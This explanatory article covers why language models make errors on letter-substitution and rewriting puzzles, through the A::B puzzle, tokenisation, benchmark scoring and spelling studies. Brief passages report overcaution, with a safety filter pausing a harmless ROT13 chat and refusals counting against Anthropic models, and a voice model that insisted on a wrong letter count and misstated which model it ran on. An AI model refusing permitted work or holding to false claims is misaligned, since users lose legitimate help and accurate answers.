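# Why frontier language models fail simple letter-substitution and symbol-rewriting puzzles

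## Rewriting puzzles and how a language model reads and answers one

In a rewriting puzzle, the solver gets a string of symbols, which need not mean anything, and one or more rules for changing it. Codes that shift every letter a few places along the alphabet are one example, and a word processor's search-and-replace command is in effect another. The Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue began studying such systems in 1914, and computer scientists still use the theory that followed to reason about programs and formulas.

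Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can attempt these puzzles from a description in ordinary English. As of December 2026 they make far fewer mistakes than in 2023 or 2024, but they still make some, which is odd given what else they can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of elementary questions, contrasts recent machine-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis with the same models' mistakes on tasks that most people would call routine. Researchers disagree about what causes these mistakes, and therefore about whether a model that gets an easy rule wrong is reasoning at all. Some apparent mistakes, though, are not the model's fault, because the puzzle has more than one right answer.

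### How the wording changes the answer

A rewriting rule is an instruction to replace one piece of a string with another, regardless of what the symbols mean. Suppose the rules are "a becomes b" and "b becomes c", and the string is "cab". If both rules apply at once to the original string, the a becomes b and the b becomes c, which gives "cbc". If they apply in turn, "a becomes b" produces "cbb", and "b becomes c" then changes both b's, which gives "ccc". The wording of the rules doesn't specify which method to use. When the rules apply in turn, their order also matters, because starting with "b becomes c" changes "cab" to "cac" and then to "cbc".

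Both readings have precedents. Thue's systems make one replacement at a time until no rule applies, so "cab" ends up as "ccc". In 1968 the Hungarian biologist Aristid Lindenmayer devised rewriting systems to model plant growth. Because a plant's cells grow at the same time, his systems rewrite every symbol in the same round, and one round turns "cab" into "cbc".

The gap is wider when the rules swap two letters. Under "a becomes b, b becomes a", the string "cab" gives "cba" if the rules act at once and "caa" if they act in turn, and a solver who keeps going until no rule fits will never stop. Applying swaps in turn also causes bugs in real programs. In September 2000, Simon Brunning told a Python mailing list about trouble with ROT13, the shift cipher that moves each letter thirteen places. Brunning's program ran the replacements one after another, so A became N and a later rule turned N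 back into A. Such a chain turns HELLO into HELLB instead of URYYB, because only the O, which comes from the second half of the alphabet, keeps its new value. Schmidt (2000), in *Multiple string replacement*, pointed to a Python function that replaces all the characters at once.

So a model that answers "ccc" to the "cab" puzzle may have made no mistake, but it will still be marked wrong if the answer key lists only "cbc". Such faults are common even in careful work. When Kelly and colleagues audited the 251 groups of questions that had passed their test on human solvers, they threw out 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording or pictures, variants that changed the task, and wrong reference answers. Adding a phrase like "replace all the letters of the original string at the same time" removes the ambiguity in the "cab" puzzle. When the wording is looser, a failure is worth rechecking before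 concluding much from it.

### The A::B puzzle

Some sets of rules avoid the trouble altogether, because the order of the steps makes no difference. One that has played a large part in arguments about language models is A::B, which comes from a programmer who posts on GitHub as VictorTaelin, in *GPTs dumb*. It has four symbols, A#, #A, B# and #B. A rule applies whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other:

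- A# #A vanishes.
- B# #B vanishes.
- A# #B becomes #B A#.
- B# #A becomes #A B#.

The prompt states these rules, works through a five-symbol example in three steps, and then presents a new string for the model to reduce until no rule fits. (VictorTaelin calls the four symbols "tokens", which invites confusion with the units in which a language model reads text. "Symbols" is safer.)

The string A# A# B# #A B# #B #A makes a good specimen. A user called mateon1 reduced it in a comment under VictorTaelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge*, the page for a 2024 prize contest over the puzzle. The whole reduction takes five steps:

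| Step | Rule applied | String afterwards | Inversions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A# A# B# #A B# #B #A | 11 |
| 1 | B# #B vanishes | A# A# B# #A #A | 6 |
| 2 | B# #A becomes #A B# | A# A# #A B# #A | 5 |
| 3 | A# #A vanishes | A# B# #A | 2 |
| 4 | B# #A becomes #A B# | A# #A B# | 1 |
| 5 | A# #A vanishes | B# | 0 |

The solver could also start with the third and fourth symbols, B# #A, since they face each other too. This gives A# A# #A B# B# #B #A, then A# B# B# #B #A, then A# B# #A, then A# #A B#, and finally B#. The answer is the same, and it again takes five steps.

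A facing pair always consists of a symbol with its # on the right, followed by a symbol with its # on the left. No symbol has a # on both sides, so no symbol can belong to two facing pairs at once. In technical terms, no two left-hand sides overlap. Rewriting one pair therefore leaves every other facing pair unchanged, so a solver can rewrite two pairs in either order and reach the same string.

Extending that result from a single choice to a whole reduction also requires knowing that the process stops, and the last column of the table shows why it must. An inversion is any two symbols, neighbours or not, where the one on the left has its # on the right and the one on the right has its # on the left. A swap removes exactly one inversion, and a vanishing pair removes at least one. Neither move creates any, so the count falls at every step until it reaches zero, when no facing pair remains.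 Max Newman proved in 1942 that a system has exactly one final result for each starting string if it always stops and any two diverging first steps can meet again. *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2025) uses the standard name for such systems, "convergent", meaning that the rules never loop and lead to the same output in whatever order the solver applies them. In A::B, the number of steps is also the same on every route.

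Counting inversions also gives the maximum number of steps. A string of twelve symbols has the most inversions, 6 × 6 = 36, when six symbols with # on the right come before six with # on the left. Six copies of A# followed by six of #B need all 36 steps, because none of those symbols ever vanish. For twenty symbols the maximum is 10 × 10 = 100. VictorTaelin gives the same limits, and an average of six steps for a random string of twelve.

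A solver can find the answer much faster, without rewriting the string, by looking at one letter at a time. This works because the two swap rules move A's and B's past each other but never change the order of the A's or the order of the B's. The solver can treat A# as an opening bracket and #A as a closing one, and do the same for B. In the example string, the A's are A# A# #A #A, or "(())", so they all cancel. The B's are B# B# #B, or "(()", so one B# is left, and that is the answer. If several symbols remain, those with # on the left come first, followed by those with # on the right, with each group in its original order.

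The short cut works just as easily on the twelve-symbol example on the contest page, A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#. All seven A's are opening brackets, so they all survive. The one B# cancels one #B, which leaves three. The result is #B #B #B followed by seven A#, which would have taken twelve rewrites to reach by applying the rules one at a time. A correct final string therefore does not prove that the model carried out the rewriting procedure, since it may have matched brackets instead. Scores are also hard to interpret because a model that rewrites faithfully for thirty steps and slips on the next gets the same zero as one that guessed.

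A puzzle with only a few rules can still be hard. String rewriting in general can simulate any computer program, and in 1947 Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently proved that, when rules can be applied in both directions, no procedure can decide in every case whether one string can be turned into another. A::B is an easy case because it always finishes, has one answer and has a modest limit on the number of steps, which is why failures on it attracted attention.

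### From the prompt to the answer

Most language models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average in English at roughly four characters per token. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In Cook's (2025) *The difference between tokens and words*, "trumpet" is a single token but "flugelhorn" becomes "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". The model receives a number for each token. Cook's tokeniser uses 1917 for "world" with a space in front of it and 10343 for "World" at the start of a sentence, and these numbers do not show that the two words share most of their letters.

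Single characters can also be tokens, and spaces affect how the tokeniser splits text. The string "cab" may therefore be one token and "c a b" three. Models use different tokenisers, so A# may be one token in one model and two in another. Researchers disagree about how much tokenisation harms performance on letter puzzles.

The numbers then go through the network, which has a fixed number of layers. One run through all of them is a forward pass. It ends with an estimate of each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. The probabilities come from training. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary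 ability* explains that developers train these models to predict the next word in sequences of text.

The network has the same number of layers however long the puzzle is, which limits how many steps that depend on one another can fit into a single pass. Suppose the model is given the seven-symbol string above and must reply with only the answer. "B#" is one token or perhaps two, so the model has one or two passes to do what took five rewrites on paper. It might succeed with something like the bracket shortcut, or it might produce a string that only looks like an answer.

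The usual remedy is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Every line it writes becomes part of the input to later passes, so each pass only has to do a small piece of the work, such as finding the next facing pair or copying the next symbol that stays the same. This method requires a lot of copying. The reduction in the table needs only 17 symbols after the starting line, but the worst string of twelve needs 36 lines of twelve symbols each, or 432 symbols, and the worst string of twenty needs 2,000. The model also cannot erase what it has written. If it drops a symbol in line three, line four starts from the damaged string, and the final answer will be wrong unless the model later notices the error and writes a correction.

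Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early one, o1. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever tends to lead to good results. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its own mistakes and try another approach when the current one was failing. SiliconANGLE (2024) described an early demonstration on a letter puzzle, in which a preview version of o1 deciphered a scrambled form of the sentence "There are three R's in Strawberry", taking dozens of steps and changing tactics several times.

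Current models have a setting for how much of this thinking they do. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models at a high and a low setting. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 6,616 tokens of thought per question at the high setting and 29 at the low one. The questions about manipulating symbols by rule came in groups of four versions, and each model tried each version four times. The high setting raised the share of groups that a model got right on all sixteen attempts by an average of 26.2 percentage points. There were only eight such groups, so the exact figure is uncertain, but an effect that large across 18 models is unlikely to be due to chance. Reports of failures should state the setting, but many do not.

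Users mostly do not see a model's intermediate reasoning. OpenAI, for example, bills customers for reasoning tokens but leaves them out of the visible answer. Someone who gets a wrong string from such a model usually cannot tell whether it misread the rule or dropped a symbol partway through.

Models can also have a code tool. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output comes back to the model as more text. This makes a puzzle like A::B much easier. The contest barred such tools, and one entrant, choltha, commented on VictorTaelin's page that running code makes the task trivial. Kelly and colleagues also barred them, because they wanted their results to reflect the model alone.

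### Finding a rule, applying it and programming it

For a language model, "following rules" covers at least three skills, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Puzzles that require working out a rule from examples are the most open-ended. Suppose a prompt shows only that "cab" turns into "cbc". The rule may be that a becomes b and b becomes c, both at once, or it may be "swap the last two letters, then turn every a into c". The first rule turns "abba" into "bccb", while the second turns it into "cbcb". A model that answers "cbcb" has found a rule that fits everything it was shown, so an error here may reflect a poor choice of examples. Kelly and colleagues put this kind of question in a separate category from symbol manipulation, but their description of it still combines two tasks, identifying a rule from small examples and then using it on a new case, so a wrong answer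 does not show which task the model failed.

Finding a rule and predicting from it can be scored separately, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) did for invented laws of physics. In a world where things decay, models got the direction of the change right but failed at the calculations that the world's rule required in each physical domain. These calculations involve numbers rather than letters and are harder than swapping two symbols, but the result shows that a model can understand the general effect of a rule and still be unable to use it.

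Applying a precisely worded rule requires no invention. Petruzzellis and colleagues break the procedure into four steps. The solver chooses a rule that fits, finds where its left-hand side occurs, works out the replacement, and puts it back into the string, then repeats these steps until nothing is left to rewrite. Each step can fail on its own. An execution error is a wrong step by a model that has the rule right. A misfire is a change to a symbol that no rule covers, and mateon1 reported a clear case in April 2024. Given a prompt for A::B, Mixtral, an open-weight model of that time, kept rewriting pairs such as A# A#, whose # signs do not face each other. Mixtral is long out of date, so its errors are weak evidence of how often a current model misfires.

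Writing a program that applies the rule makes different demands again. For A::B the program can be this short:

```
s = "A# A# B# #A B# #B #A".split()
rules = {("A#", "#A"): [],
         ("B#", "#B"): [],
         ("A#", "#B"): ["#B", "A#"],
         ("B#", "#A"): ["#A", "B#"]}
i = 0
while i < len(s) - 1:
    pair = (s[i], s[i + 1])
    if pair in rules:
        s[i:i + 2] = rules[pair]
        i = 0
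    else:
        i = i + 1
print(*s)
```

The program looks for the leftmost facing pair, rewrites it, and starts again from the beginning of the string. It prints B# for the specimen and would handle a thousand symbols correctly too. To write it, a model has to get the four rules and the stopping condition exactly right, but it doesn't have to copy long strings accurately, because the computer does that. Success with a code tool is therefore good evidence that the model has understood the rule, but no evidence that it could apply the rule unaided for a hundred steps. The tool also doesn't protect against a misreading. Brunning's ROT13 program, for example, ran exactly as written and turned every N back into an A.

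## What current models get wrong and what they get right

As of December 2026, the strongest language models solve nearly every short rewriting puzzle if they can think before answering. Their remaining errors on these puzzles are mostly intermittent or occur on long or repetitive strings. Small, cheap models fail much more often, as do some of the strongest models when the user reduces their thinking.

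The best evidence on short puzzles is Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. Its headline scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the questions and what they counted as a success.

### How the researchers chose the questions

The exam consists of 136 families of four prompts, 544 in all. The researchers started each family with one seed question, then wrote variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the details of a picture but test the same skill at about the same difficulty. In one family, the seed shows coloured lettering and asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, and a variant asks for the colours of all the vowels.

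One of the twenty categories covers "manipulating symbols strictly by rule, ignoring semantic meaning", which is close to the definition of a rewriting rule. The category has 8 families with 32 prompts in total. Another 6 families involve reordering, reversing or editing strings.

In May and June 2026 the researchers tried each candidate seed question four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, and they later filtered the variants in a similar way. The exam therefore has a larger share of questions that models get wrong than a typical set of easy questions would, and a model that gets 2% of it wrong probably gets less than 2% of everyday easy questions wrong. The filter was not strict, though, since one wrong answer from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was enough for a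 question to pass. Also, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody picked the questions because those particular models got them wrong.

People also get these questions wrong. Four people tried each seed without calculators, search or other tools, and the researchers kept only the seeds that at least three of them solved. On those seeds, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. Across all the candidate seeds, people did worst on the broad group that includes the symbol puzzles (76%) and better on pictures (84%). The models showed the reverse order on the final seeds, with 98% on the group with the symbol puzzles and 83% on pictures. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order can be compared, but the reversal makes sense because following a rule through a string is tedious for a person and current models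 are good at it.

### One right answer or sixteen

Researchers usually score a model by asking each question once and reporting the share of right answers, called pass@1. If they ask each question k times, pass@k is the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly every time. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

Kelly and colleagues use k = 4, but they had each model answer each prompt six times and calculated both scores from the six answers. There are 15 ways to choose four answers out of six. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 choices avoid it, so the prompt's pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, compared with 100% if all six were right. Its pass@4 is still 100%, because any four answers include a right one, and its pass@1 is 83%.

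The researchers score a whole family by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, so full marks require sixteen right answers, four on each prompt. Family pass@4 requires only one right answer among the sixteen.

The top five models all score 100% on the lenient measure. They get between 95.6% and 97.8% of prompts right on a single try. On the strict measure, their scores range from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

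GPT-6.2 Astra's drop from 97.8% to 92.4% is much smaller than independent errors would produce. If each attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, the model would get sixteen in a row right with probability 0.978 to the power of 16, or 70%, which is 22 points below the observed score. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the same calculation predicts 49%, but the observed score is 80.5%. Most of the errors must therefore fall in a few places on the exam.

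The models' failures cluster on single prompts much more than on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra's average pass^4 on individual prompts is 97.5%. If the four prompts in a family failed independently, its family score would be 0.975^4, or 90.4%, close to the observed 92.4%. Across the top twelve models, the observed family score exceeds this kind of prediction by only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points. Among the families where one of these models failed at all, between 61% and 85% had errors on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts.

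Neither a missing skill nor pure chance explains this pattern well. A model that lacked a skill should fail all four versions of a question, but models mostly don't. Random errors wouldn't keep recurring on the same prompt. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. Models from different companies also often fail on the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined. Something in the details of that version made it hard, although the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic as the others.

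Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once, but one right answer in sixteen is weak evidence for this. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 on single prompts is 97.9%, so it never solved about eleven of the 544. None of these failures lowers the lenient family score, because the model solved another prompt in the same family each time.

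### The symbol puzzles

The researchers give no separate score for the eight symbolic families. The closest score covers 40 families, including these eight and others on string editing, sorting, arithmetic, quantitative questions and instructions with awkward constraints. The table shows that score for the top five models and three others, at each model's highest tested and low thinking settings.

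| Model | Right on a single try, whole exam | Families right every time, whole exam | Families right every time, group with symbol puzzles | The same group, low setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% |
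| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 27.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 98.3% across the 40 families implies that it made exactly one mistake in 960 attempts, on a prompt that it got right the other five times. One wrong answer in an otherwise perfect record cuts one family's score to a third, which lowers the average to 98.3%, and a second wrong answer anywhere in the group would have lowered it below 98%. The model therefore made at most one mistake in its 192 attempts at the symbol puzzles, and the eleven or so prompts that it never solved are all outside these 40 families. By the same reasoning, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon each went wrong in only one of the 40 families.

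For these three models, then, short puzzles of this kind are close to solved. Other current models are further off. Claude Opus 5.5 gets only 75.2% of the group right every time. (Some of the shortfall of Anthropic's models on the whole exam comes from refusals, which count as failures. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of its attempts, which cost it 4.4 points on the overall family score.)

GPT-6.2 Astra writes an average of 204 tokens of thought across the exam at the high setting and 14 at the low one, and its score on the group is 41 points lower at the low setting (last column of the table). Its pass@4 on single prompts over the whole exam is 97.9% at both settings, so for this model the extra thinking prevents slips on questions it could already answer some of the time.

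The amount models write at the "low" setting also varies widely. Gemini 4 Neon performs barely worse at this setting, but it still writes 787 tokens on average, about 27 times as many as Gemini 4 Carbon. With no thinking, Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older and smaller model, got 2.2% of the group right every time, compared with 69.6% at the high setting.

Most of the remaining errors on the exam come from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, rather than from trouble with rules. The researchers used Claude Fable 5.2 to sort the failures by cause, and it attributed 73% of wrong answers to these mistakes. Claude is an odd choice of judge because it was one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the figure at 72%. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the altered detail, or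 accepted a false premise.

Few failures fell into the category closest to rewriting, which covers slips in carrying out a simple text procedure. The first judge attributed 132 failures to such slips, 111 from the smallest models and 21 from all the larger ones. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Faulty answer keys probably explain few of these failures, since an audit flagged only 3% of wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible.

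### Progress between generations

Scores on the exam have also risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used to pick the questions, got 54.2% of all families right every time, including the picture questions. Its successors GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol reached 79.1% and 86.9% on the same measure. On the group with the symbol puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9% and Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5%, but this comparison favors the newer model, since the researchers selected questions partly because the older one had failed them. Google's smaller Flash models have improved more slowly, from 66.9% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.6% for 3.6 and 76.8% for 3.8. With 40 families, these steps are within the margin of error.

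Decoding simple ciphers was once a showpiece for language models, as in the 2024 demonstration of o1, but is now a routine task. In April 2026, Sweigart gave several chatbots a message in ROT13 (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). The message asked the reader to call the writer Christopher if they could understand the text. It didn't name the cipher, so the models had to identify the rule as well as apply it. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 replied "Yes, Christopher" after seven seconds. A DeepSeek model marketed as instant took 21 seconds, and Gemini 3 Pro also answered correctly.

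Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because Anthropic's safety filter paused the chat. According to Anthropic's help page, encoded text can trigger the filter because it resembles attempts to hide forbidden requests. A tally of right and wrong answers would have counted this as a failure to solve the cipher.

One message is a small test, and this one was easy. ROT13 is the best-known shift, and the message consisted of common words and a common name, so a model could have guessed parts of it. But DeepSeek's visible reasoning shows real decoding. It tried a shift of thirteen places, converted the words letter by letter, and checked that the coded name and "Christopher" both have eleven letters. The visible reasoning also shows that "instant" models may write a chain of thought, so their success doesn't show what a model can do in a single forward pass.

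### Long strings and repetitive ones

Results change when the text gets longer. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest contrast. It tested eight open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. These models have between 2 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than frontier models, so the results are a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would score.

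The larger of these models did well on four short tasks: counting the characters in a string, checking whether it contains a given letter, recognising a palindrome and picking the longest of several strings. With four worked examples in the prompt, models of at least 27 billion parameters reached 90% or more in 25 of 32 combinations of task and model setting.

In a fifth task, models had to find the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 89%, and the other models scored between 0% and 43%. This is harder than applying a stated substitution because the solver has to search for the shortest sequence of edits.

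Every model did badly on the sixth task, which was to return exactly the characters between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best score was 6.75%, or 27 right answers out of 400. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 could count the characters of a single short string 95.8% of the time, but it succeeded on only 0.5% of these extractions. The extraction rule is no harder to understand than the counting task, but the English documents averaged 2,128 characters, and the model has to keep an exact count through hundreds or thousands of them. A person would also find that hard without marking the page, so this result is better evidence that models fail at long tasks than that they fail at easy ones.

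Extra thinking did not always help these smaller models, even on short strings. Another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, recognised palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it.

Stronger models also struggle with long text, especially when it repeats itself. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) and *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) both found that models can fail to copy long repetitive strings, though *Copying Under Repetition* found that frontier models copy random strings accurately.

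Other studies gradually increase the size of the task to find where models start to fail. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) uses puzzles from the theory of formal languages. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) uses word replacement, and in a twenty-word example even GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made all ten changes correctly. A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), distinguishes wrong replacements from misfires and from cases where the model loses its place.

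### The "seventeen" videos

On 8 July 2026, the day OpenAI released a voice model called GPT-Live-1, a content creator known as Husk asked it how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". The model answered two, but the correct answer is four (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*). Another user found that it also had trouble counting the R's in "strawberry". Dellinger notes that most models now get that one right, but developers may have trained them on the answer.

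Husk tried again in September, and this time ChatGPT's voice mode spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but still gave three as the total. It repeated that answer through several rounds of objections (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*). It had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, so the video looked like a failure by one of the strongest models.

That was wrong as well. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that voice mode still used the older GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* says the voice model hands over questions that need web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. At launch it handed them to GPT-5.5, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026). Counting the letters in one word probably didn't look hard, so the weaker model answered the question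 itself.

The video is therefore good evidence about GPT-Live-1 and about how OpenAI's product routes questions, but it isn't evidence about GPT-6. The assistant named all nine letters in order and only miscounted the E's, so spelling wasn't the problem. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections hadn't prompted the voice model to pass the question on, and the employee conceded it was a "good point".

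## The view that models cannot see the letters

A common explanation for mistakes on letter puzzles is that the model receives only token numbers, not letters. It has to produce a word's spelling from memory, much like a person who hears the word and has to say which letters it contains.

The argument also applies to writing. To change a letter inside a word, a model has to recall how the token is spelled, make the change, and then find tokens that spell the result. The result is often not a word, so it usually has no token of its own. A model could understand the rule perfectly and still fail at any of these steps, and such a failure would not be evidence about its ability to reason.

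### How byte-pair encoding builds tokens

Most language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*, developers split a large body of text into bytes, which in English are single letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A program then finds the most frequent adjacent pair, merges it into a new token, and repeats.

Suppose the text consists of "cat" three times, "hat" twice and "cab" once. The most frequent pair is "a, t", which occurs five times, so the first merge creates the token "at". The most frequent pair is then "c, at", which occurs three times, so the second merge creates "cat". If the program stops there, "cat" is one token, "hat" is two (h, at) and "cab" is three (c, a, b). Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so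 it always splits a given text the same way.

The model can apply the rule "a becomes o" directly to "cab", where the a is its own token. In "hat" the a is part of the token "at", and in "cat" it is part of the token "cat". The input doesn't show that these tokens share a letter, so the model must have learned, for each token, that it contains an a and where the a is.

Long words make this harder. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which is a single token in one vocabulary. To apply the rule "e becomes a", the model has to identify the e's in the fourth, seventh and twelfth places. It then has to assemble the answer, "unbaliavabla", from smaller tokens that it has probably never written in that order.

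### What models know about spelling

Models do learn to spell, even though most of their training never pairs a token with its letters. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, examined the embeddings of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network looks up for each token before it does any other processing. These embeddings alone held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) traced such knowledge partly to the tokeniser's merge rules and partly to meaning and grammar. (A token that behaves like a past tense, for example, probably ends in "ed".)

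Later models spell much better. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few worked examples and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of them correctly, and Amber-6.7B 58.86%. Hiraoka and Inui also trained a small classifier to read the letters from the embeddings. In the three models with large vocabularies, it got the first letter right more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. The later letters became easy to read only deeper in the network, from about 45% of the way through the layers in Llama 3. The model seems to rebuild most of a spelling during the forward pass, which presumably leaves fewer layers for using it.

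In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They gave 16 open-weight models a neutral sentence, such as one stating that it contains the word "cat", and compared the models' internal activity with their activity when the prompt asked about a letter. For a word's first, last and most frequent letters, about 70% of the information that a simple classifier could find at the word was already in the embedding. That figure is a share of what the classifier recovered for these three properties, not of the word's full spelling, so it need not conflict with Hiraoka and Inui's findings.

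Asking the question added information about the letters to the later layers. The amount added grew with model size, while the amount already stored did not reliably grow. Bigger models therefore seem to improve more at retrieving or using a spelling than at storing it. Acharya and colleagues do not establish what the later layers are doing.

Models can also fail to use information they have about letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on counting letters. Their early layers encoded information about the letters, but the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) built the spelling of each token into its embedding. This improved letter counting by 14.8%, but the models with and without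 the change both scored 0% at writing a word backwards, because they consistently wrote it forwards.

### Letters against words on the CUTE test

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests whether models can use the spellings they know. It has 14 types of question, with examples listed in *StochasTok* (2025), a paper that proposes training models on randomly split tokens. The tasks include spelling "there" and adding a b after every e in it, which gives "thebreb". Several of the letter tasks have a counterpart with words, such as adding "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue", which gives "the is sky is blue". Edman and colleagues found that most models of the time seemed to know the spellings but failed to use them for editing.

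In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues used CUTE to compare models that read tokens with models that read bytes. They trained a pair of models from scratch at each of five sizes, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, on roughly the same amount of text. They then trained every model further on a mixture of tasks that included CUTE-style questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the smallest and largest pairs.

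| Task | 200M, tokens | 200M, bytes | 3B, tokens | 3B, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 51.7 | 99.8 | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Insert letters in a word | 17.3 | 99.7 | 31.5 | 99.8 |
| Insert letters in a random string | 79.4 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Insert words in a sentence | 97.6 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Replace letters in a word | 17.2 | 99.5 | 32.0 | 100.0 |
| Replace letters in a random string | 80.6 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
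| Replace words in a sentence | 98.1 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

The word tasks are the most informative rows because inserting a word requires the same procedure as inserting a letter: find every occurrence of one item, put another item after it, and copy the rest unchanged. The smallest token model does this correctly 97.6% of the time with words and 17.3% of the time with letters, so its failures with letters can't come from an inability to follow the instruction or carry out the procedure. The main difference is that words usually line up with tokens, while letters inside words don't. The byte model handles both tasks as edits to a string of letters and does well on both.

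Poor spelling explains only part of the gap. The largest token model spells 81.8% of words correctly but manages the insertion in only 31.5%.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. A byte model splits the same text into about four times as many pieces and so does more computation, and Wang and colleagues also gave the byte models two training aids that the token models lacked. These advantages might raise the byte models' scores in general, but they don't explain why the token models do so well on words and so badly on letters.

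The smallest token model can insert a letter into a meaningless string 79.4% of the time, probably because the tokeniser has few merges that fit a string like "bdj" and so cuts it into very short pieces, many of them single letters. If so, the model does receive the letters, and its higher score on random strings supports the tokenisation view, though it may first appear to contradict it.

A rival explanation based on familiarity predicts the same result. The model might write a familiar word as it usually appears, and a random string has no usual form. Random strings differ from words in both tokenisation and familiarity, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. That requires an experiment that keeps the word the same and changes only how it is split into tokens.

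### Feeding an ordinary model one letter at a time

Researchers can run experiments that feed a model single letters, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. For example, " cat", with its leading space, could be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or " c" followed by "at". The tokeniser always picks the same split, but researchers can bypass it and use the single-letter tokens already in the vocabulary.

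Zheng and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting a letter in a word, and from 49.7% to 57.4% at inventing phrases to fit an acronym. The words were as familiar as before, so the improvement must come from how the text was split into tokens. The improvement was modest, though, and the model still got more than a quarter of the counts wrong when it received every letter separately.

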